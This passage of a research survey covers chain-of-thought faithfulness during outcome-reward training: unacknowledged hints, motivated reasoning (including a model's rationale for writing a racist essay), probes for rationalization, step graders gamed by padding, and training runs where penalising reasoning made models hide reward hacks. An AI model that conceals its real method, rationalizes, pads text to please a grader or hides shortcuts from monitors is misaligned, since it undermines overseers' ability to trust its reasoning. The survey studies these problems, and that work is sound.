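The LogiQA results show that a rationale can influence the answer without improving it. Replacing the rationale with dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computing time didn't help. Rewording the rationale made little difference, so the model probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words.

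Larger models often relied on their rationales less. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a rationale changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, reliance also fell as models got larger and as the sums got easier. This is probably because a model that can already do a task doesn't need to write out its reasoning. If so, training that makes a model better at a task could also make it rely less on its rationales.

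These tests can't settle whether a rationale is faithful, because nobody had an independent record of how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues also point out that a rationale written after the decision could still describe it accurately.

### Hints that reasoning models don't mention

Chen and colleagues applied Turpin's approach to reasoning models in 2025. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the answer, checked whether the model's rationale acknowledged it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning with outcome reward raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When a model was trained to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This last result bears most directly on entrenched errors, because training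 had strengthened a way of getting answers that the model almost never mentioned in its rationale.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. A Claude model judged that the rationale acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters explained little of the variation.

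DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The scoring method also made a large difference within Young's study. A second classifier, which first searched for key phrases, put acknowledgement of the professor at 97.3%, whereas the Claude judge put it at 53.9%. The gap probably arises because a rationale can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

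A model's reasoning sometimes acknowledges a hint that its final reply doesn't mention. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), when models followed a misleading hint, they acknowledged it in neither the reasoning nor the reply 11.8% of the time. Someone who read only the reply would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of all the cases where models followed it.

### The same answer to opposite questions

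Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without artificial hints by asking ordinary questions in both directions. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those attempts, its reasoning was that places on different continents are not south of each other in any practical sense.

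The researchers used 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no across the whole group of similar questions.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

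GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.5% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%. The rates were much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. These rates are low partly because the conditions are strict and catch only large, consistent biases.

Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. The pre-trained-only version of Llama 3.1 70B had a higher rate (3.25%) than a version trained to follow instructions (2.09%). It also isn't certain that the models decided first and argued afterwards. Rewording a question might lead them to recall different facts and so reach a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

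They also examined right answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disguised an illogical step as a proof in 18.8% of its right answers without extended reasoning and 4.4% with it. In one case it tested a single example, which failed, and then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and ruled out every other possibility. These steps resemble the miracle steps described earlier, but here there is some evidence that the model could recognize the flaw. When the researchers showed Claude its own solutions in a new session, it identified a clearly illogical step in every such case. The researchers expect these shortcuts to continue, because RLVR rewards neither correct steps nor openness about how the model reached its answer.

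### Causal importance and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to track what happens to the link between rationale and answer during RLVR.

*Causal importance* is how much the probability of the model's answer changes as the rationale is cut short. Let *pₖ* be the probability that the model gives its final answer if it must stop reasoning after *k* tokens, and *p*_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

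causal importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(*pₖ*, *p*_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two probabilities *a* and *b*, it is

JS(*a*, *b*) = H((*a* + *b*)/2) − (H(*a*) + H(*b*))/2,

with H(*a*) = −*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *a*). It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when one is certain and the other impossible.

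This example uses the problem (−8) − (−5) again, with four cut points instead of one per token. The table gives the probability of the answer −3 for two imaginary models that write the same rationale.

| Part of the rationale kept | Model that works out the answer | Model that already has the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Three quarters | 0.90 | 0.95 |
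| All | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Causal importance** | 0.24 | Under 0.001 |

*Sufficiency* measures whether a reader can recover the answer from the rationale alone. Yu and colleagues deleted any explicit statement of the answer from the rationale, then gave it to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without. The rationale scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. For example, "Subtracting −5 means adding 5, so work out −8 + 5" scores 1 because the model can get −3 without the question, while "Turn the subtraction into an addition and calculate" scores 0.

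Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. The pupil's rule ("8 − 5 = 3, and the numbers are negative, so the result is too") still lets a reader recover −3, and a model that actually used it could score well on both. Causal importance also depends on when the model settles on an answer. If the first tenth of a rationale raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.95 and the rest checked the result, the rationale would score only about 0.05, even though the model used that first tenth to reach its answer.

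### What happened over 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can mark. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning that cutting the rationale short made almost no difference to the answer.

In some tasks, the rationales became vague plans. When the model had to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers, its accuracy improved while it stopped writing out the intermediate grids. By the end of training, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, wrote only "reasoning process here" as its rationale, which was the placeholder text from the prompt. One would expect this drift when every rationale is equally likely to lead to the right answer.

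To test whether the models needed to reason, the researchers trained others to answer immediately, with everything else unchanged. On tasks where both causal importance and sufficiency had ended below 0.15, the models that answered immediately were about five points more accurate on average. On tasks where either measure was high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. In the first group, then, the models had learned to do without reasoning but still wrote something that looked like an explanation, so the low scores don't mean that training had damaged useful reasoning.

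Both measures rose reliably, rather than declining, on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. A 7-billion-parameter model also ended with higher sufficiency on more of the ReasoningGym tasks, though its causal importance stayed near zero on some. These results suggest that outcome reward strengthens the link between reasoning and answer when a problem can't be solved without working, and otherwise leaves that link unchanged or weakens it.

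*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote rationales containing useful reasoning for questions about what people know and believe. The researchers removed the final answers from these rationales and gave the rest to the model as it was before this training. Its accuracy rose by 28.3% on one dataset and 14.5% on another. This suggests that the rationales were roughly enough to produce the improvement, but it doesn't show that the trained model relied on them. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also separates useful rationales from reliance on them. It found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make reasoning easier to monitor, depending on the training data, but attributes the gains partly to closer attention to the prompt rather than to stronger dependence on the rationale.

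### Training the answer to depend on the rationale

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write clear step-by-step solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning in these solutions, leaving out the final answers, and then ran RLVR as before. These are approximate results at the end of training:

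| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without fine-tuning and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of solutions. Some of that gain may come from o3-mini's knowledge of how to solve the puzzles, but even a handful of examples changed what RLVR did to the rationales. Both measures also tended to end high on tasks where they started high, which suggests that outcome reward mostly preserves whatever link exists at the start.

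The second remedy needs no expert solutions. It adds one of the measures to the reward for each rollout:

reward = outcome reward + α × sufficiency, or

reward = outcome reward + β × causal importance.

With α or β set to 1, the added reward raised the measure it targeted and generally the other one too, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone. Three further runs with the reward for causal importance also showed no clear drop in final accuracy, though models trained on outcome reward alone learned faster at first. Yu and colleagues didn't repeat the runs that rewarded sufficiency because of the cost of the outside reader.

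A policy could earn the sufficiency reward just by copying the question into its rationale. The researchers therefore also scored the rationales after removing any paraphrase of the question, and sufficiency still improved. They didn't test whether causal importance has a similar weakness. A policy might learn to leave the decisive step until the end, which would raise its causal importance score without improving the reasoning.

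A study by Jia and colleagues gives another reason not to treat such scores as proof of faithfulness. It compared two reasoning models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet one of the study's measures, the change in the answer's distribution without the rationale, wrongly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful. Causal importance is a different measure, but it also compares answers given with more and less of the rationale.

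Jia and colleagues change the training update rather than the reward. In one version, the answer tokens can't draw directly on the question during the update calculation, so training has to improve the answer through the rationale. In another, the model still sees the question, but the learning signal can't strengthen the direct connection between question and answer. They tried these and two related methods on arithmetic with hints, on code repair where a program could cheat the visible tests, and on mathematics problems with wrong hints added afterwards. The methods generally made answers depend more on the rationale and made shortcuts more visible in the text, which is useful, but they made the model less likely to follow wrong hints only in some settings.

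### Motivated reasoning after reinforcement learning

A model's rationale can determine its answer even if the rationale was biased towards that answer from the start. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) borrows the term *motivated reasoning* from psychology for reasoning that stresses what supports an already favoured conclusion and plays down what doesn't.

Researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer one kind of answer, then tested it with a prompt containing principles that favoured the opposite kind. They named four of the five settings after what the prompt asked for. The fifth was HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

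| Setting | Training rewarded | The principles favoured |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
| Safe | The riskier of two options | The safer option |
| Risky | The safer of two options | The riskier option |
| Now | A larger payoff later | An immediate payoff |
| Later | An immediate payoff | A larger payoff later |

In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, and training favoured the best-scoring response over the worst. Training did not involve the principles. As training went on, the models in all five settings followed the principles less, and their rationales increasingly explained away the disobedience. When asked for a racist essay, one model wrote that producing it would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. Another, told to choose the greatest long-term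 benefit, took the immediate payoff and wrote that it might not need the money in a year. The effect appeared on both sides of the opposing pairs of settings, which shows that it doesn't depend on harmful content or on which option training favoured.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated each rationale from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average rating rose steadily during training. To check these ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 rationales from the Later setting on the same scale. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46. With scores of 1 and 2 counted as genuine and the rest as motivated, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.802 out of a maximum of 1. This agreement is good, but the check used only one human rater and one setting. Howe and Carroll also report that motivated reasoning could lead a weaker model to approve answers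 it would otherwise have rejected.

The prompt may have encouraged the effect. In the four settings about choices, Howe and Carroll first asked the model which answer it thought correct and only then took it through the principles, which invites the model to justify the answer it has already chosen. When they simply told the model to follow the principles, it did so more often, but in most settings compliance still declined and motivated reasoning still increased, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment once, on one small model, and every training example conflicted with the later principles. Ordinary training data would contain far fewer such conflicts, and they leave open how much that would weaken the effect.

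#### Why motivated reasoning can be faithful

Howe and Carroll treat motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness as separate faults. Motivated reasoning is a fault in the reasoning process itself, while unfaithfulness means that the text doesn't reflect that process. If the model chose the immediate payoff because it gave too little weight to next year, then a rationale that plays down next year is an accurate record of bad reasoning. A balanced argument would be unfaithful if it had nothing to do with the model's choice.

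They didn't measure faithfulness, so we don't know how many of their rationales were of each kind. But the measures above may fail to identify motivated rationales. A motivated rationale could have high causal importance, because the model needed the argument to get past its instructions, and high sufficiency, because the argument is clear.

### Signs of rationalization in internal activations

If the text is unreliable, the model's internal activity might reveal more. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model (its *activations*) as it processes text. They asked three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and sorted the responses into three main types:

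- *Motivated*: the model switches to the hinted answer.
- *Resistant*: the model keeps its original answer, which differs from the hint.
- *Aligned*: the model gives the hinted answer, but would have done so anyway.

Mirtaheri and Belkin define "motivated" more narrowly than Howe and Carroll do, and identify it by whether the answer changed rather than by reading the argument. For their probes, they kept only responses whose rationales didn't mention the hint.

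Before a model began writing its rationale, the probes could partly predict whether its response would be motivated, with an AUC of 65–82%. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another type, and guessing would give 50%. These early probes separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the full rationale. Probes applied at the end of the rationale did better than GPT-5 nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

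Another probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen on one set of questions, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the rationale, fell to near the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it prepares to answer, even though the rationale never mentions the hint. But this probe also worked well when the model hadn't followed the hint, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't prove that the hint determined the answer.

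The probes' early predictions don't necessarily show that the model had begun to rationalize. A response counts as aligned when the hint matches the answer the model would have given anyway. A probe could therefore tell motivated from aligned cases by whether the hint matches the model's first preference, or by signs that the model was unsure and so easily swayed. Either would mean that the answer was largely settled before the reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features the probes use, or whether those features help to cause the behaviour. Their method also needs labelled examples, which are easy to make with planted hints but much harder to make for a bias nobody has noticed.

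Other evidence on timing is mixed. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* found that models from three families record how likely each option is to be correct as soon as they have read it, which would let them reach a view before reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that must decide when to intervene and explain what type of intervention is needed. In cases where the base model stated the wrong type, a probe's prediction matched the stated type 40% of the time at the end of the reasoning but only 26% before it, which suggests that the explanation formed during the reasoning. For a version trained by reinforcement learning for accuracy, the match was 51% at both points, as if the explanation had been settled in advance, though neither of those results was statistically significant.

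### When correcting the text doesn't correct the answer

Unfaithful reasoning makes entrenched errors harder to find. Suppose a model gets −3 for (−8) − (−5) by applying the pupil's rule internally, but writes out the textbook derivation. The answer is right and every written step is valid, so checking the answer against a key or reading the derivation carefully won't reveal the rule. Training then reinforces both the rule and the derivation.

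The error becomes visible only on questions such as (−5) − (−8), where the rule gives −3 and the right answer is 3. If the model still writes the textbook derivation, its reasoning will lead to 3 but its answer will be −3. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports this kind of mismatch in about 15% of the trained model's errors, where the model chose the wrong option after logically correct reasoning. Some of these may be slips, but a mismatch that recurs across similar questions suggests that something other than the written reasoning is producing the answer.

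Editing the rationale has the same limitation. When Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into rationales, the answer changed on some tasks but rarely on others. Where the answer doesn't depend on the rationale, correcting the rationale presumably won't change it either. Fine-tuning on corrected rationales could then teach the model to give better explanations for the same wrong answers. Before relying on corrections, it is worth altering or shortening some rationales to see whether the answers change.

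The flaw in motivated reasoning may be visible in the text, but removing one bad argument can leave the preference behind it intact. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to both questions about the river and the salt flat, using quite different arguments to do so. Correcting only the strange claim about continents might lead it to a third argument. Asking the question in both directions, and rewarding the model only when the two answers are consistent and correct, would train against the preference itself.

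## Detecting flawed reasoning and rewarding sound steps

An outcome reward gives the same score to a careful derivation of −3 and a lucky one. A *process reward* depends on the quality of the reasoning steps, so it can score the two differently if something can judge the steps reliably. Developers usually use a *step grader* for this, a model that reads a rationale and scores each step. Many papers call it a process reward model, or PRM.

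Rewarding reasoning steps predates RLVR. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding answers with rewarding steps on grade-school word problems. Rewarding only the answer produced about as many right answers with far less labelling, but models needed feedback on their steps to get them right. In their best system, 3.4% of right answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier one. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained graders on human labels for individual steps. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond Correctness* that these graders were much better at picking the best of many sampled solutions than graders trained only on whether the final answer was right.

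### How developers build step graders

Lightman and colleagues had people mark whether each step was correct in model-written solutions to competition math problems, and released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K. Such labels measure the validity of reasoning directly, but they are expensive, and few people can check hard mathematics.

Wang and colleagues removed the human labellers in 2023 with a method called Math-Shepherd. It cuts a rationale off after step *k*, lets a model finish it N times, and scores the step by how often the result is right:

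*v*(*k*) = (continuations from step *k* that reach the right answer) / N.

A bad step should make the right answer harder to reach, so the score should drop at that step. The method needs only an answer key, but sampling eight continuations for each step of a ten-step rationale adds 80 samples.

These labels measure whether a step tends to lead to the correct answer, not whether it is valid. In the (−8) − (−5) example, nearly every continuation after a step that applies the pupil's rule ends in −3, the correct answer. The step therefore scores close to 1, and a grader trained on such labels learns to approve it. A valid first step in a hard problem may score close to 0 because the model can't solve the rest. A grader trained on estimated labels therefore inherits the weakness of the answer filter that it was supposed to correct.

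A third kind of grader writes a critique before giving its verdict. It can be a general language model instructed to grade or one trained for the task. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the example of ThinkPRM, which writes out its checks step by step and needs far fewer step labels than graders that output only a score.

### Finding the first wrong step

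*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of these graders. It contains 3,400 mathematics solutions written by 12 open-weight models. For each solution, the grader must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none.

One of the problems asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and arrives at 28 when the answer is 152. The later steps follow from the false identity. The task in this test is to find only the first error, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a valid deduction from a false premise counts as wrong.

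The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. A grader that recognises 90% of the error-free solutions but finds the first error in only 40% of the flawed ones scores 55%. A grader that approves every solution scores 0 because it finds no errors.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the labels, and they found it hard too.

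| Source of problems | Right answers with a wrong step | Faulty solutions on which the first three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 67% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 59% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 53% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% | 48% |

When the first three experts disagreed, Zheng and colleagues brought in up to two more. They discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three experts agreed. The table covers only the remaining solutions, so it understates the disagreement. The figures for right answers use a broad definition of error that includes missing justification.

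In the original tests, existing step graders generally failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. Most of the graders whose training Zheng and colleagues describe had learned from sampled continuations. A grader that the researchers fine-tuned on the human labels in PRM800K did better, as did general models that wrote critiques. OpenAI's reasoning-specialised o1-mini beat the best open-weight model. All these models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger at mathematics.

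Researchers have since moved to harder tests. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) leaves out ProcessBench because its solutions are much shorter than those in newer benchmarks. It instead uses Hard2Verify, which has human labels for every step of solutions to open-ended problems. In the Hard2Verify paper's test of 29 graders, the strongest process reward models scored between 0.35 and 0.60 on the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps caught and the share of right steps passed. Flipping a coin for each step would score 0.50, so some of these models were no better than chance. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) also describes finding errors in reasoning as difficult even for strong graders and critics.

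A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones may still fail to find wrong steps. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) stresses that these are different abilities that need separate tests.

Step grading has spread beyond mathematics to areas where errors are harder to define. The audio benchmark by Zhao and colleagues includes errors such as mishearing speech and reporting sounds that never occurred. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers models that use tools, whose mistakes may be impossible to undo. It has 8,509 human step labels, on which annotators agreed 89.1% of the time, and a third category for steps that neither help nor harm. Current models had trouble telling these neutral steps from errors. Weaker agents had a misleadingly high share of correct steps because they stopped early, so a reward based on that share could teach a model to stop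 early too.

### What the grader needs to see

A grader detects flawed reasoning much better when it has a worked solution to compare against. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 30,000 responses that reached the right answer to a question about an image through flawed reasoning. In one, a model correctly counted four horses, but only because it missed one and invented another behind a fence. The study measured how many of these responses two judge models rejected.

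| Reference given to the judge | 32-billion-parameter judge | 235-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 51% |
| Final answer | 50% | 55% |
| Full solution | 82% | 82% |

Knowing the final answer hardly helped the judges, since every response already had it. With a full solution, the smaller judge did as well as the larger one.

The last row makes the method look better than it is. The researchers selected responses that the smaller judge had rejected when given the full solution and that the larger judge had also rejected. Human reviewers confirmed flaws in 95.8% of the 1,000 responses they inspected, but the test excludes flaws that both judges miss. The set also contains no sound responses, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. A judge with a reference solution might well reject valid arguments that take a different approach.

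Better grading did improve the trained model. Giving the judge the final answer instead of the full solution lowered the model's average on eight benchmarks from 66.7% to 64.7%. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, a model trained on data in which 30% of the responses had flawed reasoning scored 61.3% on a visual mathematics test, compared with 63.1% for a model trained on clean data. The flawed responses made no difference on a test of fine visual detail. These losses are small, like those from scattered errors in the earlier fine-tuning experiments.

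### Adding step scores to the reward

The obvious way to use a step grader in training is to average its scores over the rationale and add the result to the outcome reward:

reward = outcome reward + *w* × average step score,

where *w* sets the weight of the grader's opinion. Ye, Yu and colleagues tried this with *w* at 0.8 and found that it did worse than outcome reward alone. Responses grew longer and longer as the policy filled them with wordy, repetitive steps that the grader liked.

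Padding a rationale with trivial steps raises its average score without fixing its bad steps. Suppose a rationale has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, for an average of about 0.73. If the policy adds 12 trivial restatements that each score 1, the average rises to about 0.93. Using the lowest step score instead of the average would prevent this, but the policy could learn other tricks, such as wording the weak step so that the grader passes it.

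#### PROF

Ye, Yu and colleagues propose an alternative, the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), which uses the grader to choose which rollouts to train on and leaves the reward unchanged. It has four steps.

1. The policy writes more rollouts than training will use, and an answer checker marks each as right or wrong.
2. The step grader scores every rollout by its average step score, with a deduction for rationales that have only one step or too many.
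3. Among the right answers, PROF keeps the rollouts with the highest scores. Among the wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection (PROF-POS) or those with the lowest scores (PROF-BOTH).
4. GRPO trains on the survivors, with as even a split between right and wrong as the group allows.

Suppose eight rollouts on (−8) − (−5) include five right answers, two of which use the pupil's rule. If PROF keeps four rollouts, it keeps two with right answers and two with wrong ones. If the grader marks the rule as flawed, both right answers that PROF keeps come from sound reasoning, and training reinforces only those two.

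PROF has to rank rationales with right answers separately from those with wrong answers. Rationales with wrong answers often contain many good steps, so a single ranking removes too many rationales of one kind. Using a single ranking was the worst of the variants the researchers compared.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
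|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 23.4% | 11.6% |
| Outcome reward | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| Step scores added to the reward | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF-POS | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF-BOTH | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

The gains over outcome reward are at most three points, and PROF-BOTH did slightly worse than outcome reward on Llama. The step grader came from the Qwen family, so Llama's writing was less like the text it was trained on, and PROF-BOTH relies on the grader for wrong answers as well as right ones. Adding the grader's scores directly to the reward lowered Llama's result by eight points. With a weaker grader of 1.5 billion parameters, PROF still brought the 7-billion-parameter model to between 50.5% and 51.0%.

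PROF is an imperfect filter. Claude judged that 26.28% of the right answers among 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had flawed reasoning. Dropping the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, whereas dropping half at random would remove 50%. About 18% of the remaining answers still had flawed reasoning, and the filter also removed about 44% of the answers with sound reasoning.

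After training, Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% of correct answers from the model trained with outcome reward alone and 6% of those from the model trained with PROF. That difference is small compared with the fall under outcome reward alone, from 26% before training to 8% after. The fall fits Wen and colleagues' theorem better than Ding and colleagues' finding that the share stayed near 30%, although the samples before and after training may have covered different questions.

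PROF also reduces, but doesn't remove, the incentive to write steps just to score well with the grader. A wrong answer can't earn reward through high-scoring steps. But among right answers, a rationale that the grader scores highly is more likely to be kept and reinforced, whether or not its steps are sound. PROF also doesn't penalize the rollouts it drops, so it withholds reinforcement from a flawed method that reaches right answers but doesn't train the model against using it.

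### Ranking right answers against one another

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) compared several rewards on questions about images. They looked for responses whose rationale leads to one conclusion but whose final answer is another. In one case, the model derived *x* = −11 and then answered 10, which was correct. All runs started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and used the same training questions, with eight rollouts each.

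One run used outcome reward alone. A second added the average score from a visual step grader. In a third, a 20-billion-parameter language model separately scored each rationale from 0 to 1. In the fourth, the same model ranked all the correct answers to a question together, with ties allowed.

For a group with K right answers, the ranking becomes a score

*s* = (number ranked lower + ½ × number tied) / (K − 1).

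Training subtracts the average score of the right answers and adds the result to the outcome reward. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, and the judge puts A first, B and C equal second, and D last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives:

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Ranking reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +1.79 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.89 |
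| D | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 |

With outcome reward alone, A and D would both have an advantage of +1. With the ranking, training reinforces the best rationale and neither reinforces nor penalizes the worst. The ranking also provides a training signal when all eight answers are right, a case in which outcome reward stops correcting flawed reasoning.

These are the results, as percentages of all the test questions. A separate judge decided whether the rationale supported the answer.

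| Reward | Right answers | Right, but inconsistent with the rationale | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With step grader | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With separate scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Outcome reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but the share of questions with both a right answer and a matching rationale hardly changed. That share reached about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps, then fell back. Across all answers, right or wrong, the rationale disagreed with the answer in 6% of cases at step 60 and 19% at step 140.

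The step grader kept inconsistency low, but accuracy didn't improve. Jia, Zhang and Jiang suggest that the policy's writing drifted away from the grader's training text. Ranking achieved the highest accuracy and the lowest inconsistency. When the judge repeatedly evaluated the same responses, ranking also gave rewards with 37.6% lower variance than separate scoring.

The harm from outcome reward depended on the training questions. When the researchers trained the same model on GSM8K, whose questions are text-only and have open numerical answers, inconsistency on the image benchmarks fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. They caution that the two training sets differ in many ways, so images may not explain the difference.

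A consistent rationale, such as one that applies the pupil's rule, can still be unsound. The ranking judge looked for invalid steps, but the published measure doesn't show how many the judge removed.

Ranking has two further weaknesses that follow from the formula. First, if every right answer in a group uses the same flawed method, they tie and all keep the full outcome reward. Second, if all eight answers are right but the judge marks one down for a trivial fault, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, the same penalty a single wrong answer would receive among seven right ones.

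### When training teaches a model to hide its shortcuts

Every method that scores the rationale rewards the model for writing whatever scores well. Wordier text is a fairly harmless result because it is easy to notice. It is worse if the model keeps using a flawed method but leaves it out of the rationale.

In October 2026, Google reported a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details and calls these shortcuts *reward hacking*, meaning that the model earns reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

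| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Searching the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have suggested that the problem was going away. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The experiment was small and not part of any production model, and the model still mentioned most hacks at the end. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

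Other developers have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected two earlier models. It proposes changing only the reasoning in some rollouts and checking whether the reward changes. It also argues that reading the reward function's exact input for 100 random samples would probably have caught the error. With 8% of episodes affected, a sample of that size would miss the error only about once in 4,000 times. An earlier error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss it.

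Redwood Research doubts that these accidents caused most of the damage. Models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their final reply, so training that shapes the reply probably shapes the reasoning too. Grading only the written solution, and not the longer reasoning before it, is therefore a sensible but limited precaution. Redwood Research also suggests that this training pressure mainly affects thoughts the model didn't need to write down. If so, the reasoning should remain most informative on problems the model can't solve without writing it out.

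Rewarding valid steps has a different aim from penalising mentions of shortcuts, and nobody has shown that step graders cause models to hide flawed methods as much as those penalties do. But they could, because even a perfect step grader would approve a textbook derivation that the model hadn't used to reach its answer.

### What formal proof removes and what it leaves

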